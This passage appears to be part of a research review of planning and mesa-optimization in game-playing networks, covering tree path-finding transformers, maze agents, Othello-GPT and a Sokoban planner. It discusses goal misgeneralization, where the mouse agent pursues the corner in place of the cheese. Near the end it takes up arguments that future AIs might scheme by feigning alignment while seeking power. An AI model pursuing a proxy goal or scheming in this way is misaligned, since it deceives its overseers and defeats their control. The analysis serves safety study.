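where x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ the solved one. A network that has learned this perfectly will turn every pixel of the route from white to red at the same steady rate. If the measurement counts a pixel as red once it passes some threshold, the whole route will cross that threshold together. It would also have to know the full route from the first step, when the picture contains no red, so the moment at which the route becomes visible says little about when the network found it.

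### Climbing a tree from the goal

Researchers have recovered much of the procedure that one transformer uses to find paths in small trees. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children. A tree is like a maze without loops. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, then the goal, which is always a node with no children, and then the root. It must write out the path from root to goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

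In a smaller tree, node 1 is the root and has children 2 and 3. Node 2 has children 4 and 5, node 3 has children 6 and 7, and node 6 has children 8 and 9. The goal is 9, so the correct path is 1, 3, 6, 9. The network must first choose between 2 and 3, and nothing about those two nodes alone shows which is right.

In the first layer, the network copies each parent's label to the place in the list where its child appears. The entry for 9 now also holds 6, for example. The same layer copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network will make its prediction. Each following layer then looks for the connection that leads to the node it has just reached, and copies the parent:

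| Layer | Connection found | Chain held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 9 |
| 2 | 6 to 9 | 9, 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 9, 6, 3 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 9, 6, 3, 1 |

The chain has now reached the root. The node just before it in the chain is 3, so the network writes 3. It then runs again to choose the next node.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. It works well because every node has only one parent, so the path up never branches. A procedure that started at the root would have to choose a branch at node 1 and might have to backtrack.

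The researchers tested the account by swapping layers' attention outputs between trees. If layer 3 supplies the node two steps above the goal, its output from a different tree should work equally well, provided that the same node is two steps above the goal there. They made the corresponding swap for each layer, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is a stricter test than showing that damage to a layer causes errors, because it checks what the layer contributes as well as whether it matters.

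This procedure can climb at most five steps because the first layer does the preparation and only five layers remain to climb the tree. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores these partial chains at input positions it no longer needs. Suppose the main chain has climbed from the goal G to B, and another has climbed from B to A. The network can join them at B to move up several steps at once. A probe read the stored chains with an F1 score of 92.8. Replacing them with chains from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on five-step paths, and a substantial effect on longer ones.

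The last two layers add a rule of thumb that raises the scores of the current node's children and lowers those of nodes with no children, which steers the network away from immediate dead ends. Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as a fallback for when the chains don't reach far enough. It often works on long paths because the trees that contain them tend to have fewer branches.

This network has look-ahead, because it uses information about the far end of the path to choose the next step. The evidence that it uses the chains, and doesn't merely represent them, is about as good as any in this field. When it runs several chains in parallel, they are fragments of a path, and it joins the ones that connect. It doesn't score candidate plans, so it doesn't search in that sense. The task gave it no reason to compare routes, because a tree contains only one route to the goal.

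The result comes from a very tidy setting, in which the input uses different symbols for a node as parent and as child. Brinkmann and colleagues mainly analysed lists ordered from the bottom of the tree upwards, although they saw similar mechanisms in other orders. The result also depends on the network's fixed number of layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies shallow transformers that may write down intermediate steps on the same kind of problem. Such a network can write the path from goal to root and then reverse it, using written steps in place of the extra layers that Brinkmann and colleagues' network needed.

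### Knowing the maze

Other studies have examined how transformers represent a maze before they output a route. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to solve mazes. A linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single position in the input. The network had therefore combined, at that position, information that was spread across a long list.

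*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used mazes on grids of up to 7 by 7. It applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and identified features for individual connections in the maze. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the features play a causal role, and that the networks could reason with more of them active at once than they had in training.

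However, finding a map of the maze inside a network does not show that the network has a plan. The input already contains every connection, so a probe that recovers them shows that the network has organized its input, but not where it will go. If editing a connection in the map changes the route, the network uses the map, but any path-finding procedure would pass that test, whether it works back from the goal, fills in dead ends or picks each step by a crude rule. To show a plan, researchers would have to read and edit later steps of the route before the network outputs the first one. Brinkmann and colleagues came much closer to this, because the chains in their network contain the nodes between the current position and the goal.

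### The cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. In the basic version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner, and this is the behavior it is best known for. Hubinger suggested this kind of test in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the task with a simpler maze generator.

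Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them in pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that bumped into walls would have failed in a more ordinary way. Formally, they require that the agent earns little reward and that, on average over its behaviour τ,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt is the probability of that behaviour if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev is its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal. The definition depends only on behaviour, so an agent can meet it without planning.

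Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a square region in the corner and enlarged the region from 1 to 16 squares across. With larger regions, the agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. In another version, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal that isn't a location.

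Knutson and colleagues suggested that goal misgeneralization may also explain why DT-Net fails on mazes with loops. The comparison seems loose insofar as the mouse navigates well but to the wrong place, while a DT-Net drawing with a loop left in it shows a flawed route that still leads to the right place.

### Editing the agent's target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the upper right. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and takes a picture of the maze as input.

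Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model with three measures of distance predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near. Straight-line distance from the fork made a difference even after the researchers accounted for path length.

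Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network mark the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze, with high activations around the cheese. To check that the agent uses these channels, they replaced all 11 with their values from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, although they also carry a little other information.

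The researchers could also redirect the agent by hand. They set a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. It was harder to steer the agent by editing when the target was far from the usual path to the corner.

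Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese in a sample of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, while subtracting it had no effect. The two edits also worked when combined. The agent thus has at least two targets that researchers can influence separately, and which one it pursues depends on the maze. These results don't settle whether either target is a mesa-objective.

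None of this shows that the agent plans. The cheese channels mark a destination, whereas the arrows in the Sokoban agent mark the squares along the way. Mini and colleagues did not probe for the agent's future moves or try to change its next step by editing a later one. The agent's skill in new mazes suggests that it computes something about distant walls, because the right turn at a fork can depend on a dead end many squares away. But these mazes have no loops, and a stack of convolutional layers could perhaps handle many dead ends with a local rule like DT-Net's. The effect of straight-line distance is mild evidence against planning, at least in the choice of target, because an agent that compared the lengths of both routes would have no reason to prefer cheese that is close by but on the other side of a wall.

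## Othello models: an internal board without a demonstrated plan

Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to represent an Othello board without ever seeing one, often comes up in discussions of planning in neural networks. Researchers examined it with probes and edits, much as others later examined chess and Sokoban networks. The Othello researchers read and edited the model's representation of the present position, whereas Jenner and colleagues read future moves from a chess network.

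### Learning the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some effort.

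Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, treated each Othello game as a sentence with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give the network the board, the rules or information about which squares are neighbours, and they did not reward it for winning. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

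Memorization doesn't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network, compared with about 26% on random weights. The trained network evidently held the board in some form, but it was unclear how much the probe was computing itself rather than reading from the network.

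Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had difficulty reading the board because the discs were labelled by colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc encoded as "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is to recover the colour. A linear probe can't do this, because no weighted sum of the two gives the colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares.

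Nanda and colleagues also tested a baseline that guesses each square's most common state at that point in the game, which was right only 61.8% of the time. The comparison matters because a high probe score may only reflect what the input already reveals, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*.

### Changing one square

Suppose it is Black's turn. In column E, E4 is black, E5 and E6 are white, and E7 is empty. Black can play E7, because that traps the two white discs. In row 6, D6 is empty, E6 and F6 are white, and G6 is empty. Black can't play G6, because there is no black disc at the far end.

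Now researchers edit the network's representation of E6 from "yours" to "mine". Nanda and colleagues did this by adding one vector to the activations x at each layer:

x′ = x + α·w

where w is the probe's direction for "mine" and α sets the size of the change. On the edited board, E7 no longer traps anything, because the disc next to it is black. G6 becomes legal because it traps F6 against the new black disc on E6. The list of moves in the input hasn't changed and still implies a white disc on E6. If the network uses its internal board, the probability of E7 should fall and that of G6 should rise.

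If Black had ten legal moves before the edit and has ten after it, researchers compare the network's ten most probable moves with the ten that are legal on the edited board. A network that ignored the edit would make two errors, by including E7 and leaving out G6. Li and colleagues counted errors this way in 1,000 positions, using a more complicated editing method. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited boards, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The simple vector addition did about as well, with 0.10 errors.

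These editing results are among the cleanest in the field, and they leave little doubt that the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves. The results on impossible boards are especially convincing because the network cannot have memorized which moves follow them.

But the edit concerns a disc already on E6 and changes which moves are legal in the current position. In the Sokoban corridor levels, researchers edited a step that the agent would take later, and this changed its current push. The Othello edits involve no future step, and the network can correctly predict whether E7 and G6 are legal without representing the position that would follow either move.

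*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) separates three things that people often conflate under the name "world model": representing the structure of an environment, tracking one's situation within it, and using that information to guide predictions or actions. Othello-GPT does all three to some degree. To plan, it would also have to work out the positions that would result from moves not yet made. For example, choosing between E7 and G6 by look-ahead would require representing which discs each move flips and how White could reply.

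Othello-GPT updates its internal board when a new move appears in its input. An outside program could therefore use it for search, much as MuZero's tree search uses its learned model. The program would add an imagined move to the input, read the resulting board with a probe and repeat this for many lines of play, so the search would take place in the program rather than in Othello-GPT.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how the network handles the rules that connect one position to the next. They inserted illegal moves into games and found that linear probes could distinguish these from legal moves and identify whether the player had used an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or moved out of turn. This is evidence that the network represents the rules as well as the board, but the probes classify a move already in the input. The paper leaves causal tests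 of these representations to later work.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't compute the board in one forward pass by replaying the game one move at a time and flipping discs along the way. That can take about 60 sequential updates, and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that it does represent which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes its predictions.

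In 2024, a group of researchers, two of whom later worked on a team led by Singh, proposed that the network relies on many independent heuristics. One neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is correct if the opponent has just trapped discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and its own disc on D4. But the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owned them, so it is sometimes wrong. Later layers usually correct these errors. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

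The 2024 project found similar rules for choosing legal moves. Neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detected about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Ablating one of these neurons lowered the probability of the move its pattern makes legal by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, but hardly affected other moves. The researchers presented this as an interim result and couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

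In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, which uses a set of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron will be. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, whereas removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

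Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons were as specific as their rules implied. A square can be legal because of a diagonal line in one position and a row in another, so they ablated only the neurons for one pattern. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of cases when it depended on the ablated pattern, and in 0.76% of cases when it depended on the other. This is good evidence that the neurons act as their rules describe. But in about two thirds of cases where the move depended on the ablated pattern, it kept at least a tenth of its probability, which Singh and colleagues took as a sign that other mechanisms contribute too.

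Other findings fit the same account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from an Othello-GPT with one layer, which is too few for a long sequence of updates. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the full-size network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Most squares are full by that point in the game, so a crude rule about an empty square's surroundings may be enough to identify legal moves. The internal board still matters at this stage, since editing it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

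Some evidence also suggests that local rules don't explain everything. More than half of the layer 5 neurons fell short of Singh and colleagues' threshold. Singh and colleagues also cite research that found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without using such rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello at once. Probes trained on one variant could edit the internal board in another nearly as well as probes trained on that variant. The board representation is therefore fairly abstract, although the network could still compute it with many narrow rules.

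People disagree about how much a bag of heuristics differs from an algorithm. One commenter on the 2024 project pointed out that a short program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once. On this view, the distinction depends on whether a short description generates all the rules. The A4 neuron is evidence against such a description for Othello-GPT, because its rule is slightly wrong and applies in only one place. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often have real internal models whose competence is spread over fragments that are reliable only locally. This seems a fair description of Othello-GPT.

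Both accounts concern how the network computes the current board, not whether it plans. They still matter for interpreting the planning results, because if narrow rules can produce an accurate board that the network demonstrably uses, they could also produce an accurate and useful representation of a future move.

### What random games reward

The training task gives Othello-GPT no reason to plan. When a player has N legal moves and picks one at random, the network's average loss is

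−(1/N) Σ log q(m)

where the sum runs over the legal moves and q(m) is the probability that the network gives to move m. The loss is lowest when every legal move has a probability of 1/N. Nothing in the formula depends on what happens after the move. A network that correctly saw that E7 loses the game would have to give it the same probability as G6.

Random games also contain no planned moves for a probe like the one used on Leela to detect. Leela can represent the third move of a chess puzzle in advance because the best first move fixes much of what follows. When a random player has ten legal moves, even a perfect predictor would guess the next one correctly only 10% of the time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes such data as capturing "valid move sequences rather than strategic depth".

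This argument makes planning very unlikely but doesn't exclude it, because networks sometimes learn things that their training doesn't require. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes an experiment that retrained a network from predicting Othello moves to predicting the board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network seemed to recover enough of the board to work out the legal moves, which suggests that it had learned little more than it needed.

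### Expert games and networks trained to win

Look-ahead would help a network more in predicting expert moves than random ones, because experts choose moves for their consequences. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on championship games and measured how much the network's representation of each square affected the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal, while in the championship network many other squares mattered too. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the championship network had learned to make strategically good moves. It could have done so with heuristics about the current position, such as a preference for certain parts of the board, and they did not test whether it represented later moves.

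The championship network's internal board is also much less reliable. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both networks by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones as they generated a game. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately. Expert play may not be the cause, because the championship network also had far fewer training games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million. But a network that can't keep track of the game after an unusual move is unlikely to look ahead accurately.

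Stronger Othello networks exist. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes convolutional networks that learned from expert moves and played at a high level without search. The paper attributes their strength to associations between board patterns and good moves, and says they do not explicitly compare future positions. This describes the program's design and doesn't establish whether the layers compare future positions internally. *MiniZero* (2023) covers Othello networks trained with the AlphaZero and MuZero methods, whose policies learn to match the results of a tree search. As with Leela, learning look-ahead could help the policy network match those results.

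No published study appears to have tested the Othello networks for planning, so the evidence from them concerns the present board and not future moves. Researchers could probably run such a test by adapting the experiments on Leela Chess Zero.

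## Whether these networks are mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that searches through a space of options and chooses among them using an explicit internal objective. The most direct claim that such a network exists is about the Sokoban agent. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing the agent's planning process and what they called its learned value function. They said this function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty of 0.1 points per step.

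The word "agentic" distinguishes Taufeeque and colleagues' claim from an earlier one by Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, and so optimize a regression loss internally. Taufeeque and colleagues considered this "hardly agentic behavior". The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require agency, but the Sokoban claim matters more for safety because the agent's objective, if it has one, concerns the results of its own actions.

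A year earlier, in 2024, the same team, Taufeeque and colleagues, had concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. They had failed to train a probe to read the value of each plan, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They changed their view after studying the weights. They later published the weight study under the title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which no longer mentions search or a value function. Even so, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", while describing its value function as only "sort of" one.

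### Options and search

The agent keeps its plan in path channels, parts of its memory where a high activation at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some weights start paths at the boxes and the targets, and others extend these paths square by square until they meet. At a fork, the channels for two directions can be active at once. These channels then suppress each other, and the stronger one stays active.

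Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the memory at first, and one took over within about two game steps. When the researchers set the suppressing weights to zero, both routes stayed active. So the agent represents competing options and settles on one. A random process could also settle on one, but a search has to choose based on where the options lead.

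The best evidence for that comes from a larger level, 20 squares by 20. A path growing back from the target reached a fork and continued straight, because the weights for extending a path straight ahead are stronger than those for turning. It then ran into a wall. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the weights that extend paths carried these values back to the fork. The network then switched to the other branch, which led to a solution. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the agent planned a route through the wall.

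They repeated the intervention at similar moments drawn from 512 levels. It stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels, which hold moves within about ten steps. The lower figure is unsurprising because negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions.

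This meets the team's own definition of search, which allows partial plans and rough evaluations, but the search is very local. The agent plans for each box separately and does not work out whole future positions. As far as anyone has shown, it evaluates a path by little more than whether the path is blocked or has connected. The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch boxes, and the order of pushes is a large part of what makes Sokoban hard.

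### Where the objective would be

In AlphaZero, the objective is easy to find because the search program reads a value for each position and favours lines that lead to high values. If a programmer reversed the sign of those values, the same search would favour losing lines.

Researchers have found no component in the Sokoban agent that takes in a finished plan and returns a score. The activation that represents pushing a box right from a given square also serves as the value of that push, and a plan's overall value emerges as the activations at different squares strengthen and weaken one another. This may be why the value probe failed in 2024.

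Something like a goal is still visible in the weights, but only as part of the path-building procedure. Some weights start paths at targets, others stop paths there, and eight channels mostly mark where the targets are. To make the agent push boxes into corners instead, a researcher would have to change the weights that start paths, the weights that stop them, and probably any others that keep boxes out of corners. The Sokoban studies report no attempt to change the objective without changing the planner.

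A simpler experiment would be to write a false target into the eight channels and see whether the agent plans a route to it. If it did, researchers could direct the planner to any square, much as they steered the maze-solving mouse by editing the channels that mark the cheese. But the edit would change where the agent represents the targets, not its goal of pushing boxes onto them.

The answer therefore depends on which passage of the 2019 paper one applies. Its definition of an optimizer requires an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Elsewhere, Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective more loosely, as whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select between possible outputs. The Sokoban agent has a criterion in this looser sense, since it selects the path with the strongest activation, but no one has shown that it has an objective separate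 from its procedure. Hubinger and colleagues warned that particular networks would be hard to judge without a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

Jenner, who worked on the Leela study, doubts on similar grounds that the network has a replaceable objective. In a commentary on the results, Jenner wrote that any search in Leela would be full of chess heuristics and could work without representing the aim of winning anywhere. On present evidence, the Sokoban agent has no replaceable objective, or "goal slot", either.

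A mesa-optimizer in the strict sense would use an explicit estimate of success to choose its moves. Both networks contain such an estimate, but neither chooses moves with it. In the Sokoban agent, the estimate is a second output that predicts future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. In Leela, it is the value head. In most of the puzzles where Leela finds the right move and then drops it, the value head ranks the outcomes correctly but the policy still plays the wrong move.

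The maze solvers are further from the definition. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post by a researcher at FAR.AI, which also produced the Sokoban weight study, calls one of them "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. It adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to teach much about more capable mesa-optimizers. Even this qualified label seems generous, since the network eliminates squares and never ranks routes. The mouse has a destination that researchers can move, but nobody has shown that it plans. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT plans either, and it has no apparent objective beyond predicting legal moves.

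### The missing step cost

If the Sokoban agent's value function leaves out the step cost, the agent might have a goal of its own. The total reward for solving a level with four boxes in T steps, starting with no box on a target, is

10 + 4 − 0.1T

Two plans that solve the level therefore differ in reward only through T, so an agent that maximized reward would choose the quicker one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the agent chooses between routes on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the agent's memory at the start, each with its last two squares missing. The agent completed both and kept the longer one, losing roughly 0.6 points to extra pushes. It kept the longer route because that route's final stretch was straight and arrived with a higher activation. When the researchers left three squares missing from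 the longer route and two from the shorter, the agent kept the shorter one. The agent apparently keeps whichever route connects first, and length has no direct influence.

In ordinary play, however, no route has a head start. Paths grow by one square per convolution, so the shortest usually connects first. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths in the same way, without adding up lengths. It explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. If a programmer started it halfway through with a misleading record of what it had already explored, it too could return the longer path, but we wouldn't conclude from this that it had a different goal.

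The bias towards straight paths may also act as a proxy for the penalty on each step. After pushing a box to the right, the agent is standing to the left of the box. To push the box down, the agent must first walk two steps to get above it, so each turn in the box's route reduces the score by about 0.2 points. This is a plausible reason why training made the weights for straight paths stronger, but nobody has tested it.

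So the difference from the reward looks much more like another way of getting short paths than like a different goal. Taufeeque and colleagues call it benign. The evidence for a separate goal would be stronger if the agent reliably and competently gave up reward for something else in a situation that arises in normal play.

The agent's pacing fits this reading. The penalty for standing still is not part of the agent's input, so the researchers had to train a new agent for each penalty to see how it affected pacing. Training seems to have built the penalty's effect into the agent's propensities. If the agent instead weighed the penalty against the benefits as it played, its activations should represent the penalty somewhere, and researchers should be able to edit that representation.

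### Why training would produce an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues had few examples in 2019, so they argued from general features of tasks and training methods. The game networks now allow some comparison with their predictions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that internal search is useful when an environment contains many situations that each need a different policy. Sokoban fits this description well, since each of the 900,000 training levels needs its own solution. Othello-GPT also saw an enormous variety of positions, but the same rules determine the legal moves in all of them, so the argument gives no reason to expect search there. The Sokoban result casts some doubt on the paper's suggestion that keeping AI systems on restricted tasks would make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, because Sokoban is a very restricted task and training on it still produced a planner. The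 variation among problems within a task seems to be what matters. A direct test would be to train agents on 10, 1,000 and 900,000 levels and check which agents develop path channels.

Compression is another reason to expect search. A general path-finding procedure is shorter than a list of every turn through a complicated maze, so a strong enough pressure for simplicity could produce a general solver even if training used only one maze. The Sokoban agent is compressed in this way, because convolution applies the same small set of extension weights at every square. Othello-GPT, whose design does not make the squares of the board share weights, learned separate rules for the same pattern in different places. But a short, general procedure, such as the dead-end filling that one of the maze networks seems to approximate, need not be an optimizer.

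This also weakens the argument from generalization, which is that search can adapt immediately to a new situation while heuristics cannot. Dead-end filling adapts to new mazes without search. The Sokoban agent's planner generalizes only to a limited extent, because the activations in its path channels fade as a path gets longer. Training had produced a fairly general procedure but tuned its weights for small boards. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update these activations by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, where it had previously failed beyond 15 by 15.

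Limits on computing time should favour heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the shallowest possible circuit for solving a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Leela must answer in one forward pass, and it fits the general expectation, since there is evidence that it looks ahead along short lines but none that it searches a tree. But Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that a network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's strength without any evidence of a tree counts somewhat against that guess, although Leela learned from the results of a search and not from reward alone. The Sokoban agent has memory and can gain computing time by pacing, and there is better evidence that it selects between alternatives than there is for Leela.

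An optimizer also has to be reachable. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that mostly have to improve performance, and an optimizer may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. Taufeeque and colleagues examined this by measuring the weights between direction channels in saved copies of the agent:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

Here, self is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, and cross is the average weight between different directions. The measure is +1 when each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others. It was around −1 for the first 10 million training steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights that extend paths developed in a separate phase. Extending paths is probably useful even before the agent can choose well between them, so the planner could have developed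 in stages.

Four more agents, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same suppression between directions. Training can evidently produce this kind of planner without difficulty, at least with this design and this game. These results don't show whether training would produce a planner with a separate, replaceable objective as easily.

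### One objective or many habits

Some writers doubt that training tends to produce a single objective. Quintin Pope discussed one such view, shard theory, in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Shard theory holds that an advanced AI system may have a mixture of desires that different contexts activate, and may never ruthlessly optimize one coherent objective.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes how an agent makes decisions without necessarily becoming what the agent seeks. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This is different from being a mesa-optimizer, because an agent could meet Turner's definition without any internal search, and a mesa-optimizer could pursue something other than reward. Critics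 object that the argument covers only a narrow class of training methods, and the essay does limit itself to model-free policy-gradient training, the kind used to train the Sokoban agent. That agent shows no sign of being a reward optimizer, and its input doesn't include the reward.

Much of what researchers have found in game networks looks like a collection of habits. The mouse goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, depending partly on straight-line distance. Leela's last layers sometimes replace a winning sacrifice with a safe move. In Sokoban, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network chooses, in ways unrelated to which plan is better. The agent also tends to extend its paths towards boxes and targets only when these are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

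The Sokoban agent also has a planner, and it uses the same one on every level, which is hard for shard theory to explain. One could describe pacing as a habit triggered by an unfinished plan, and the planner as a tool that other habits use. But if a planner can count as one more contextual habit, it is hard to say what finding would count against the theory.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that shard theory describes a real stage in how agents form values, but argues that training moves them past it. Each update tends to leave the agent needing less correction. An agent built from separate habits will need further correction whenever a new context exposes a bad habit, while an agent that pursues the rewarded outcome directly will not. Over enough varied training, the updates should favor the second kind of agent.

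The game networks suggest that training pushes an agent towards a unified objective only in situations that occur in training and where having one affects reward. Leela is still cautious in rare positions, probably because training never included them. After two billion steps of training, the Sokoban agent still kept the first path to connect, presumably because this earned nearly the same reward as comparing lengths would have.

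A separate dispute is over which objective a mesa-optimizer would end up with. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the usual form of argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and nothing strongly favours the Ys, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so training will probably produce a goal that is not.

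Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to an argument in a report by Joe Carlsmith that future AIs might scheme, meaning they would pretend to be aligned while planning to gain power. According to this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because schemers could have many different goals while non-schemers must have benign motives. Belrose and Pope pointed out that parallel reasoning would imply severe overfitting, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Yet neural networks usually generalize well. One reply is that researchers had to discover the techniques that prevent overfitting, and nobody has yet found equivalent techniques for preventing scheming.

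The known flaws in game networks seem to come from their architecture and training rather than from a random draw among possible goals. The Sokoban agent's rule for choosing paths follows from how convolution spreads information, and the mouse's attraction to the corner follows from where the cheese was in training. This supports Belrose and Pope's point that we learn little from counting possible goals unless we know which ones training favours. Training can still favour the wrong goal, as it did with the mouse.

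### What a narrow planner can test

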